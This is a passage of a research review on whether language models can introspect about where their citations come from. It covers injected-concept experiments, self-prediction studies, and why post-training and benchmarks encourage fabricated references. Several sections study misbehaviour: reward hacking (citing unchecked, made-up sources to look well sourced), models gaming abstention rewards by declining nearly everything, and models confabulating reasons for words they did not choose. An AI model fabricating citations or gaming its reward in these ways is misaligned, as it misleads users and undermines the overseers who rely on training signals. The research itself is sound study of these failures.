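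Suppose a model recalls 70 of the 100 references it writes and adds "I remember this paper" to all of them. The statement is true 70 times, but it doesn't help a reader tell which references the model recalled, because it never varies. An observer who knows that models recall famous papers more often might guess from citation counts and be right 80 times. To pass the test, the model would have to be right more than 80 times, and its statement about a paper would have to change if someone removed its memory of that paper.

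Lindsey adds two stricter requirements. First, the internal state must not influence the report through the model's earlier output. If a model doubts a reference because the page numbers it has just written look odd, it is proofreading rather than introspecting. Second, the model must represent that it is in a certain state, not merely put the state into words. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence on the second requirement. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, accept a weaker notion of introspection. They count a model's correct inference of its own temperature setting as a minimal case, but not a model's account of how it wrote a creative text.

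The last requirement matters more for theories of the mind than for citations. A reader could rely on the words "I remember" just as well if a strong memory of a paper produced them with no further representation in between.

### Models predicting their own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In a typical question, the model had to give the second character of the response it would write if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

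Before being trained to do so, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of prompts. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with only 31.8%, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

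Another experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

The ability is narrow. The models couldn't predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" (74.5% accuracy against 76.5%). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about, which would explain why it can do this only for short outputs.

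If they are right, a model's ability to predict its own answers doesn't help it much in reporting where a citation came from. A model might correctly predict that it would name Shazeer as the first author of the Switch Transformers paper without having any information about whether the name comes from a memory of the paper or from a guess about the field.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection. A model may predict its own behavior best because no other model is as similar to it, even if it has no special access to its internal states. A fair test compares it with a nearly identical model, such as the same model retrained from a different random starting point.

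They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. For each pair, they measured the model's actual preference as

ΔDirect = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

where *P*(*S*) is the probability that the model assigns to sentence *S*. They also asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer. Then they calculated how well each model's answers matched its own probabilities and those of every other model.

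The models usually identified the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities. But the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities was never above 0.25, and was no higher than similarity between models would predict. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result. Song and colleagues conclude that the answers reflect knowledge of language but show no privileged access to the model's own probabilities.

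Song and colleagues note that Binder's models had special training, while theirs had none, and that larger commercial models might behave differently. The experiment that changed GPT-4o's behaviour also partly addresses their objection, because the models before and after the change were nearly identical. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that even without special training, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). However, they compared models from different developers and families rather than nearly identical ones, so similarity may explain their result.

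### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey tested this more directly by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether its reports changed too. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activity that followed the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might insert a thought into its activity, added the pattern, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

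At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. It made no false claims in 100 trials with nothing inserted. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the insertion before it mentioned the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own output. The insertions also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. This is good evidence that some reports depend on an internal state, although the model failed in most trials. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

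*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported that a concept had been inserted in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had inserted.

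They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. On their account, a correct name comes later, because the inserted pattern pushes the model towards writing the word. In support, they found that wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones often came later. When they stopped the insertion before the model began to answer, the model reported insertions about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept less often when the pattern had been inserted at later layers.

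Some of the reports may also reflect a readiness to agree with strange suggestions. At one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. But at the settings Lederman and Mahowald rely on, it made this claim less often than it reported an inserted thought, and they regard the detection as genuine introspection.

Singh and colleagues question even that. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activity" and "my activity is unusual" are always true or false together. Singh's team therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activity. Four open models often reported an insertion in these trials too, even when instructed to tell the two cases apart. Singh's team couldn't test the Claude models this way. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that models don't simply translate a disturbance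 into an answer when asked to locate it. But its criteria allow anomaly detection as a first step.

An anomaly detector would be a poor guide to where a citation came from. Piecing together a plausible reference is normal for a language model, so it need not trigger the detector. Even if it did, the model might not be able to tell why. GPT-4.1's Switch Transformers reference combined a remembered title with other details that were mostly wrong, and a general sense that something was off wouldn't show which details to distrust.

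### Telling its own words from supplied ones

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a question about sources. The model read a sentence and was asked for the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". The model usually called the word an accident when asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and made up a reason for it, when Lindsey inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the reply. Inserting the pattern after the reply had no such effect.

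The model therefore seems to use its earlier activity to judge whether a word was its own. This meets the requirement that the report depend on an internal state. Such a report can still be wrong, since in the experiment the model reported choosing a word it hadn't chosen.

The word-pair study by Ranjan and colleagues tested the same kind of judgement without altering any activity. In one experiment, the researchers asked the six models straight away whether the second word of a pair was their own or supplied. In the other, the model worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half with its own second word and half with a supplied one, before answering questions about them. The researchers ran 4,800 of these longer conversations, half with feedback.

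| When the question came | Own words identified | Supplied words identified |
|---|---|---|
| Straight away | 100% | From about chance to 100%, depending on the model |
| After the block, no feedback | 38.5% | 76.3% |
| After the block, with feedback | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| After the block, all conversations | 47.6% | 66.4% |

In the immediate test, most errors on supplied words occurred when the model had failed to copy the word correctly. If a model writes "table" when the researchers supplied "chair", the right answer about the source is unclear. After the delay, copying errors no longer explained the results. Without feedback, the models identified as supplied only 79.1% of the supplied words they had copied correctly.

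Performance varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Llama 3.3 70B could tell its own words from supplied ones fairly well even without feedback. With feedback, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 systematically mistook each for the other. After the delay, the models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right.

The delay consisted only of more text, so in principle the models could still have looked up the answer. But Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default. If that was too short for the longer conversations, the models would not have seen the earliest pairs, and some of their errors would be due to the missing text.

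Whatever the cause of the errors, the study tests a model's memory of a conversation, not of its training. The test counts any citation written without retrieval as the model's own words, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model had recalled a citation or invented it.

Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and others that does involve knowledge from training. Steinmetz Yalon and others gave models a false statement, such as "Rome is the capital of France", that contradicted a fact learned in training. They measured how strongly the fact and the false statement each showed up in the model's layers and sorted the cases into three groups. The model then saw 30 labelled examples and had to predict the group for new cases. Success was supposed to show that the model could tell whether its memory or the supplied text had the stronger influence.

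Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", as represented at the input to the model's first layer.

| Model and task | Model's own predictions | Classifier that sees only "France" and "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the remembered belief | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, strength of the supplied belief | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the remembered belief | 48% | 57% |
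| Gemma 3 27B, strength of the supplied belief | 42% | 50% |

The models did no better than classifiers that saw part of the question. The comparison is slightly uneven because the classifiers' training examples came from a set of 450, while the models saw only 30. The result shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the models used it. Still, a good score on a test that allows the shortcut can't be evidence of introspection. For citations, the corresponding shortcut would be to answer "I remember it" whenever the topic or author is well known.

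### Whether training helps

Training can improve some of these reports. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, first found that asking small models whether they detect an insertion doesn't work. In Llama 3.1 8B, an insertion made the model more likely to answer "yes" to that question, but also to "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?". The researchers therefore showed models ten sentences, altered the activity for one of them, and asked which one it was, because a general tendency to say "yes" can't help a model answer that question.

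They then trained models on examples with the correct sentence number. Averaged over many layers and strengths, accuracy for a Llama model with one billion parameters rose from 9.6%, about chance, to 60.6%. Accuracy rose less for larger models, from 14.4% to 34.7% with three billion parameters and from 16.8% to 28.3% with eight billion. Both larger models had already reached 100% at their best settings before training, so the training mainly made them accurate on a wider range of insertions.

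Hahami and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to a new task, picking which of two sentences had received the stronger insertion. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, though they present this as a sign of a general ability. The model did reach 100% at its best settings, so some of the training carried over, but not reliably.

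Training can also help models name what they detect, so untrained models' failure to do this isn't a fixed limit. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models that detected up to 95.5% of insertions and correctly named 71.2% of concepts that hadn't appeared in training, with no false alarms.

These tasks may be unusually easy to learn. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether OLMo 3 32B could identify which of nine sentences had been altered, and compared its answers with a probe's at different stages of training. After 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%, which is above chance.

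An inserted pattern therefore leaves an easily found trace, and a model can learn to report it without being able to inspect itself more generally. The trace of a half-remembered paper is probably much fainter. The early results also show that a good citation probe wouldn't prove that the model could report the same information.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied a model's reports about something it had learned, which is closer to the case of citations. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, showing it only examples of the right choices. One character, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines according to hidden weights for features such as noise and price. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to state the weights and compared its answers with the weights implied by its own choices.

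Early in training, the model's choices correlated strongly with the intended preferences (0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with its choices (0.25). Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although training had not included reporting. Smaller models with four and eight billion parameters learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

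The location of the information seems to matter. In the model that reported accurately, the preferences were located about five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference must be available early enough for the parts of the model that put it into words. In a 14-billion-parameter model, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers led to much more accurate reports. They also compared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in the accuracy of their reports. The models that reported more accurately used more similar internal components for choosing and for reporting.

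This is the best evidence that accurate reports can develop without direct training, though a Gemma model of similar size became accurate without the delay. It also suggests that a model could reproduce references well long before it could report which ones it remembered. However, the model was describing a character's preferences, so its reports may be ordinary knowledge about the character. The reports also describe what the model had learned rather than how it learned it.

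### Familiarity without a record of the source

A more basic objection to asking models about provenance is that ordinary training stores no record of which document taught the model what. Introspection can't find a record that doesn't exist, and training a model to answer anyway would teach it to make one up.

This objection is strong against statements such as "I learned this from a 2019 review article", but much weaker against "I remember this paper". The latter requires only that training left a trace of that work and that the model can tell a strong trace from a weak one, not that it remembers where it encountered the reference. The known-entity features in Gemma suggest that models have some signal of this kind.

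Familiarity is still only a partial answer, because a model may recognize the author and not the paper. Singh and colleagues note that when people judge their own memory, they often rely on how familiar something feels rather than on the memory itself. Lindsey similarly observes that a model studied earlier appears to use one mechanism to detect whether it knows a name and another to retrieve facts about it. For the paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy, a familiarity signal would justify "I know this author", but a user would probably take it to mean "I remember that this author wrote this paper".

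The closest evidence on whether models can report the strength of their knowledge comes from a 2022 study by Kadavath and others, in which models learned to predict whether they would answer a factual question correctly. Binder and colleagues describe its comparisons between models as mixed but generally positive. However, a lucky guess counts as correct in such a test, so the test doesn't separate recall from inference.

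None of these experiments asked a model whether it had recalled a citation, or whether a given text was in its training data, and then compared its answers with those of an observer. It is unclear whether anyone has done so.

A direct test could train two small models on the same ordinary text plus fictional references. For each reference, a separate coin toss for each model would decide whether to include it in that model's training data. Researchers would then ask the first model which references it had trained on, and train the second to predict the correct answers for the first. Neither the wording of a reference nor the second model's own memory of it would help, so the second model could do no better than chance. If the first model did better, it would be using its own memory. To extend the test from exposure to recall, the researchers would check which references the first model could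 complete from a fragment. They would also include some that were not in its training data but were easy to guess. If it answered "I remember this paper" for those as well, its answers would reflect how easily it could generate the reference rather than whether it had a memory of the paper.

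## How ordinary training encourages fabricated citations

Even if a model can tell a remembered paper from a guess, ordinary training may discourage it from saying when it is guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: a model can't learn every rare fact people ask about from text, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

### Facts that appear only once

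The argument about rare facts applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those are the only mention of that person's birthday. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next mention would be of a person whose birthday had not yet appeared is about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. The share of facts that appear only once therefore shows roughly how much the text leaves out. A model can only guess the missing birthdays or decline to answer, and a base model often guesses because it imitates text in which people state dates.

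Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on a base model's error rate. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them whose question gets an answer only once in the text, and *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated to its training text. With 100 million examples, 20% of them one-offs, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the limit is

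error rate ≥ 0.2 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000
≈ 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.18

The model would state a wrong birthday at least 18% of the time, even if the training text contained no errors.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Ordinary base-model training keeps δ small because it rewards the model for matching how often answers occur in the training text. Post-training can move the model away from those frequencies, so the limit doesn't make fabrication inevitable in an assistant.

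This argument applies only partly to references. Page numbers are nearly arbitrary, but a model can often infer a journal or a likely author from the topic, which would let it do better than the formula suggests. But the limit holds even for a model that perfectly remembers everything it has seen once. Wei and colleagues controlled how often a text appeared in training and found that real models don't remember this well, so they may do much worse.

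### Tests that reward guessing

Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns on average

1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*

If a benchmark gives a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty, a model with a 2% chance of giving the right title will score better on average by giving it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its rubric could still rank an admission of uncertainty below an answer with made-up details.

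The same researchers published a newer version of the argument in *Nature*. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answers nearly everything and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, yet o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy.

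In a test of a simple remedy, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice, compared the two answers, and declined to answer if they disagreed. The models gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who chose between methods by accuracy alone would reject the remedy.

However, benchmark scores aren't the rewards models receive in training. Kalai and colleagues reply, plausibly, that developers use the scores to choose their data, methods and models. But neither paper tests whether changing the grading during training makes a model guess more. Post-training can also discourage guessing, since Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for references in the tests by Topaz and colleagues.

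Grading references only on correctness also gives a model no incentive to report whether it remembered them, since a recalled reference and a lucky guess get the same score.

### An experiment on post-training

Naboulsi tested whether post-training increases fabrication and whether reward hacking is the cause. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the goal is an answer with real sources, and the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced. A person or program that doesn't look up the citations can't tell the two apart.

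The study was pre-registered, meaning that Naboulsi filed the hypotheses and the planned analysis before putting the questions to any model. There were 900 questions, divided equally between American federal case law, medicine and other academic research. Each field had 100 questions of each of these kinds:

- **Well known.** These questions ask about real, widely cited works. The academic ones all had at least 1,000 citations.
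- **Obscure but real.** These concern works with 2 to 49 citations, which a model is unlikely to have memorised.
- **Unanswerable.** These concern works that don't exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for similar titles and rejected any question that came close to a real work.

Under the reward-hacking hypothesis, Naboulsi expected the reward for looking well sourced to raise fabrication most on obscure questions, where a real source exists but the model doesn't know it. If fabrication came only from a lack of knowledge, post-training should affect obscure and unanswerable questions similarly, because the model can't retrieve the right work for either.

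Twelve checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) answered the questions without search. They came from three families: Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family had a base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, a version further trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and the final release. In the Tülu models, the last stage of training rewards answers that software can verify.

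Every checkpoint answered each question under four prompts. One contained only the question. The others added a request for at least two academic citations, a request for a thorough answer of at least three paragraphs, or a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. This produced 43,200 answers.

### What post-training changed

On obscure questions, the estimated share of answers containing at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. These figures depend on the imperfect checker described earlier, so the direction and rough size of the change are more reliable than the exact percentages.

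Much of the rise occurred because post-trained models cite more. An answer with no citation counted as free of fabrication, and base models seldom cited anything. The table compares base and final versions across all questions and prompts. Its last column shows the fraction of answers with a fabrication among those that cite something.

| Family | Answers that cite something | Answers with a fabrication | Share of citing answers with a fabrication |
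|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 5% → 76% | 3% → 49% | 62% → 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 21% → 80% | 9% → 53% | 44% → 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 19% → 84% | 9% → 41% | 48% → 48% |

Among answers that cited something, post-training barely changed the chance of a fabrication in the OLMo and larger Tülu models. That chance rose clearly only in the smaller Tülu model. After post-training, its citing answers also contained more citations (about 1.8 each, up from 1.2), so each had more chances to include a fabricated one.

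This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a base model that rarely cites may do so on different questions from a model that cites all the time. Still, it changes the meaning of the headline result. For two of the three families, the data suggest that post-training taught models to cite much more often without noticeably changing their ability to give real citations. This still harms users, because far more answers contain a fabricated source.

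The rise in fabricated citations began early, with training on example answers accounting for 60% to 68% of it, depending on the model family. Training on preferred answers then added 12 to 16 percentage points, and the last stage changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

### What the prompts changed

Post-trained models fabricated much more often when asked for citations. An estimated 34.2% of their answers contained a fabrication when they saw only the question, compared with 73.7% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. Asking for a long answer instead raised the share to about 45%, so length alone explains roughly 11 points of the 39-point rise. The remaining 28-point gap between the citation and long-answer requests depends partly on how Naboulsi corrected the checker's mistakes. Without that correction, the gap is still 13 points.

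In base models, the same request lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%. Under that prompt, the base models mostly stopped citing sources, so the drop isn't a sign of honesty.

The next table shows the share of answers that contain a fabrication, by question type. It combines base and post-trained models, so the rates are lower than those for post-trained models alone.

| Prompt | Well known | Obscure | Unanswerable | Answers that cite something |
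|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16% | 29% | 55% | 68% |
| Asks for two citations | 45% | 51% | 61% | 67% |
| Asks for a long answer | 14% | 30% | 68% | 70% |
| Permits uncertainty | 11% | 8% | 14% | 32% |

The request for citations had its largest effect on questions about well-known works, where fabrication nearly tripled. This may be because a model remembered the work in the question but had to make up another to give two citations.

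An answer with more citations is also more likely to contain a fabricated one. If each citation has an independent 40% chance of being fabricated, 40% of answers with one citation will contain a fabrication, as will 64% of answers with two. Answers that cited anything averaged 1.3 citations when the prompt was only the question and 2.2 when it asked for citations. By a rough calculation, that increase alone would raise the share of citing answers with a fabrication from about 50% to 69%, but the actual share was about 78%. Naboulsi's own adjustment for the number of citations also greatly reduced the prompt's effect but did not eliminate it.

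Compared with the question alone, permitting uncertainty cut fabrication by about three quarters on obscure and unanswerable questions, but by only 29% on well-known ones. This was mainly because models cited less often. Among answers that still included citations, the share with a fabrication also fell, from about 50% to 35%.

Encouragingly, a single sentence reduced fabrication most where models had the least to remember. The models may have had some usable sense of which works they knew, although an unfamiliar topic could have prompted the same caution. The results don't show how many correct citations the models withheld. Naboulsi describes abstention in these models as "near zero", which is hard to reconcile with the share of answers containing citations falling from 68% to 32%. Perhaps that description covers only explicit admissions of uncertainty, while most models left the citations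 out.

### A judge that doesn't check

Naboulsi then tested whether a judge that never checks citations would prefer post-trained answers. The judge was a simple classifier with four inputs: the number of citations, how closely they followed a standard format, and how plausible the author names and the venues looked. Naboulsi trained it on 14,400 Tülu answers, half from base models and half from post-trained ones. On 3,600 pairs of OLMo answers, it preferred the post-trained answer 86% of the time.

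Almost all of this preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the judge called a tie in 856 of 904 pairs and chose the post-trained answer in 38 of the other 48, for a preference rate of 51.6% with ties counted as half. More convincing formatting and names therefore added very little.

The 86% result is weaker evidence about rewards than it appears. The judge apparently learned to prefer post-trained answers because its training data marked them as preferred, and it then recognised the same difference in another model family. This shows that post-trained answers in both families contain more citations, but not that the models were rewarded for including them.

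*Search Arena* (2025) provides more direct evidence from real users. It analysed people's choices between answers from models with web search and found that they preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A reward based on such choices would favour adding citations, even irrelevant ones. But these models could search the web, so the finding doesn't directly concern references from memory.

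Many developers use language models instead of people as judges, and the models' preferences are less predictable. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared human judgements of answers to scientific questions with those of four open models. Citations affected the models' preferences differently from people's, and the effect also varied among the four models. Developers therefore have to check whether a training reward favours citations for each judge they use.

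### Is this reward hacking?

Naboulsi's answer is "possibly, but not proven". The results broadly fit the hypothesis, since post-trained models fabricate more often, especially when asked for sources, and a judge that only counts citations would prefer their answers. But several findings count against it or have a simpler explanation.

Naboulsi did not find the predicted concentration of fabrications on obscure questions. With each stage of training, the odds of a fabrication (the chance of one divided by the chance of none) grew 1.09 times as much on obscure questions as on well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.21. The interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference.

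The study also covered 12 of the 23 checkpoints in its registered plan, so it had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. After seeing this result, Naboulsi added three more checkpoints from the original list under a rule fixed before those three answered any questions. This raised the chance of detection to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

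This seems to be good evidence against a special effect on obscure questions but only weak evidence against reward hacking in general. A reward that counts citations without checking them gives a made-up paper the same score on any question, so it could easily produce the observed rise in fabrication across all questions.

The timing is a bigger problem for the hypothesis, because most of the rise came from training on example answers, before the models had been trained on any preferences or rewards. Imitation can explain the rise at this stage. If the examples contain references, a model learns that good answers contain references, including on topics where it remembers none. Rewards could still have contributed indirectly if models trained on rewards had written some of the examples. They could also explain some of the smaller rise at the preference stage.

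Qwen2.5-72B, one of the added checkpoints, complicates the comparison between base and post-trained models. It is labelled a base model but behaved like a post-trained one. When the prompt asked for citations, its share of answers with a fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, while the share fell in the other three base models. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Qwen's developers may have included example conversations in base training, in which case imitation alone could again explain the behaviour. But we don't know how they trained it, so we can't rule out an influence from rewards.

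The simplest explanation for the prompt's effect is that post-trained models follow instructions. A model that has learned to do what users ask will supply two references when asked for two, even if it remembers only one. The comparison with long answers doesn't rule this out, because asking for citations is itself an instruction.

Instruction-following and reward hacking can also overlap. If human raters reward a model for supplying the requested citations without ever checking them, the model learns to comply by making them up. This is a form of reward hacking, because the training rewards the appearance of compliance. The two explanations differ on whether an unchecked reward makes a model fabricate more than it would from following instructions alone.

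### An experiment that would decide it

Naboulsi says settling the question requires varying the reward during training. Researchers could copy a model that has already learned to follow instructions from examples, then train the copies on the same questions with different rewards. One group would receive a reward for every citation, checked or not. Another would receive it only for citations to works that exist. A control group's reward would ignore citations. Each group should include several training runs, since a single run might differ by chance.

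The researchers would then ask every copy for exactly two references on new topics, while allowing it to decline. They would compare only the answers that gave two references, so that differences in quantity couldn't explain the result, but they should also report how often each group declined. If the copies rewarded for unchecked citations fabricated more than the control group, the reward would be the cause. If the two groups fabricated equally often, instruction-following would be the better explanation.

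A positive result would show that an unchecked reward can cause fabrication, but not that it did so in Tülu 3 or OLMo 2. Researchers could check this by looking up the citations in the pairs of answers used to train those models. If the preferred answers tended to contain more citations, and many of the extra ones were fabricated, then training would have rewarded fabrication directly.

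## Rewarding honest statements about sources

Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" favour guessing, so researchers have tried training models with rewards that favour honesty. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. Scoring requires labels for what counts as a good answer. Developers can easily label whether a cited work exists, but not whether the model remembered it.

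### Rewards for declining to answer

The simplest change is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a correct reference earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong reference costs *k* points. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, giving the reference earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, a model with probability *p* of being right gains points on average by answering only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. The only label needed is whether the answer is right.

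Telling a model about the penalty isn't enough. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) warned 11 leading models that a wrong answer to a maths, medical or science question would cost up to 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% of the questions wrong. In Naboulsi's tests, by contrast, one sentence permitting uncertainty greatly reduced fabrication. It may be easier for a model to leave out a citation than to leave a question unanswered.

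Using the penalty as a training reward worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard maths problems. With no penalty, it got 11.4% of them wrong. A penalty of 1 reduced this to 6.25%, and the model still got 87.6% right. A penalty of 10 reduced it to 2.75%, but the model then declined to answer 34% of the problems.

A model can game this reward by declining everything. On logic puzzles, a smaller model did this when the penalty for a mistake was 20 points. Without a penalty, it had answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong, which would have lost it more than 2 points per puzzle on average under the 20-point penalty. With a 10-point penalty, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles early in training but later declined only 10% of them.

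In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain why some models get stuck declining almost every question. Such a model rarely answers, so it gets almost no evidence that some answers would earn points. Developers usually add a second penalty for drifting away from the original model, but this penalty also has less effect once the model almost always declines. The risk of getting stuck arises when answering every question would lose points on average.

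In the main experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the easy ones fell from 100% to below 1%, though it still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to respond. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed, and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps.

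Other results with a penalty of 1 are mixed. *KARL* (2026) reports that a model declined to answer too often early in training and never recovered, while *TruthRL* (2025) found that its model kept declining at a moderate rate. The condition Che and colleagues identified could explain the difference, because it depends on how many of the training questions a model can answer.

References written from memory easily meet that condition. Topaz and colleagues measured 31.8% accuracy for models released in 2026. At that accuracy, a model that always answered would lose about 1.7 points per reference with *k* = 3, counting any wrong field as a mistake.

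The training method can also change the threshold unintentionally. Many methods sample several answers to the same question and rescale their scores by how much they vary. If the model declines in 15 of 16 attempts and gives a wrong reference in the other, the wrong reference gets a rescaled score of −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 10. A correct reference in its place would get +3.9. The penalty therefore acts as if it were 1, and the threshold falls to 50%. A developer who had set *k* = 3 would be training the model to give references to which it assigns a 60% chance of being right.

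### Search agents that can decline

In *To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues applied abstention rewards to search agents, which are models that look things up over several steps before answering. Their agent was a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that searched Wikipedia to answer questions requiring facts from more than one article. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0, and declining earned a reward *r*. Answering has the higher expected score when *p* is greater than *r*, so *r* = 0.75 sets the same threshold as *k* = 3.

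A fixed reward for declining failed badly when the agent learned to search from scratch, because learning to search takes many steps and the agent can decline without learning anything first. Even with *r* = 0.05, it ended up declining 99.9% of questions, although the same agent got 49.3% right when declining earned no reward.

The researchers therefore set a different reward for each question. They first measured how often an agent trained without abstention got the question right, and then set

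*r* = 1 − *p*^γ

where γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, a question that the agent gets right 30% of the time has *r* = 0.21, so answering pays. At 10%, *r* is 0.37 and declining pays. The break-even point is about 25%. A further adjustment lowers *r* whenever the agent declines more often than expected and raises it when it declines too rarely.

The table shows results for agents that had first learned from 5,000 example searches. They are averages over three sets of questions.

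| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

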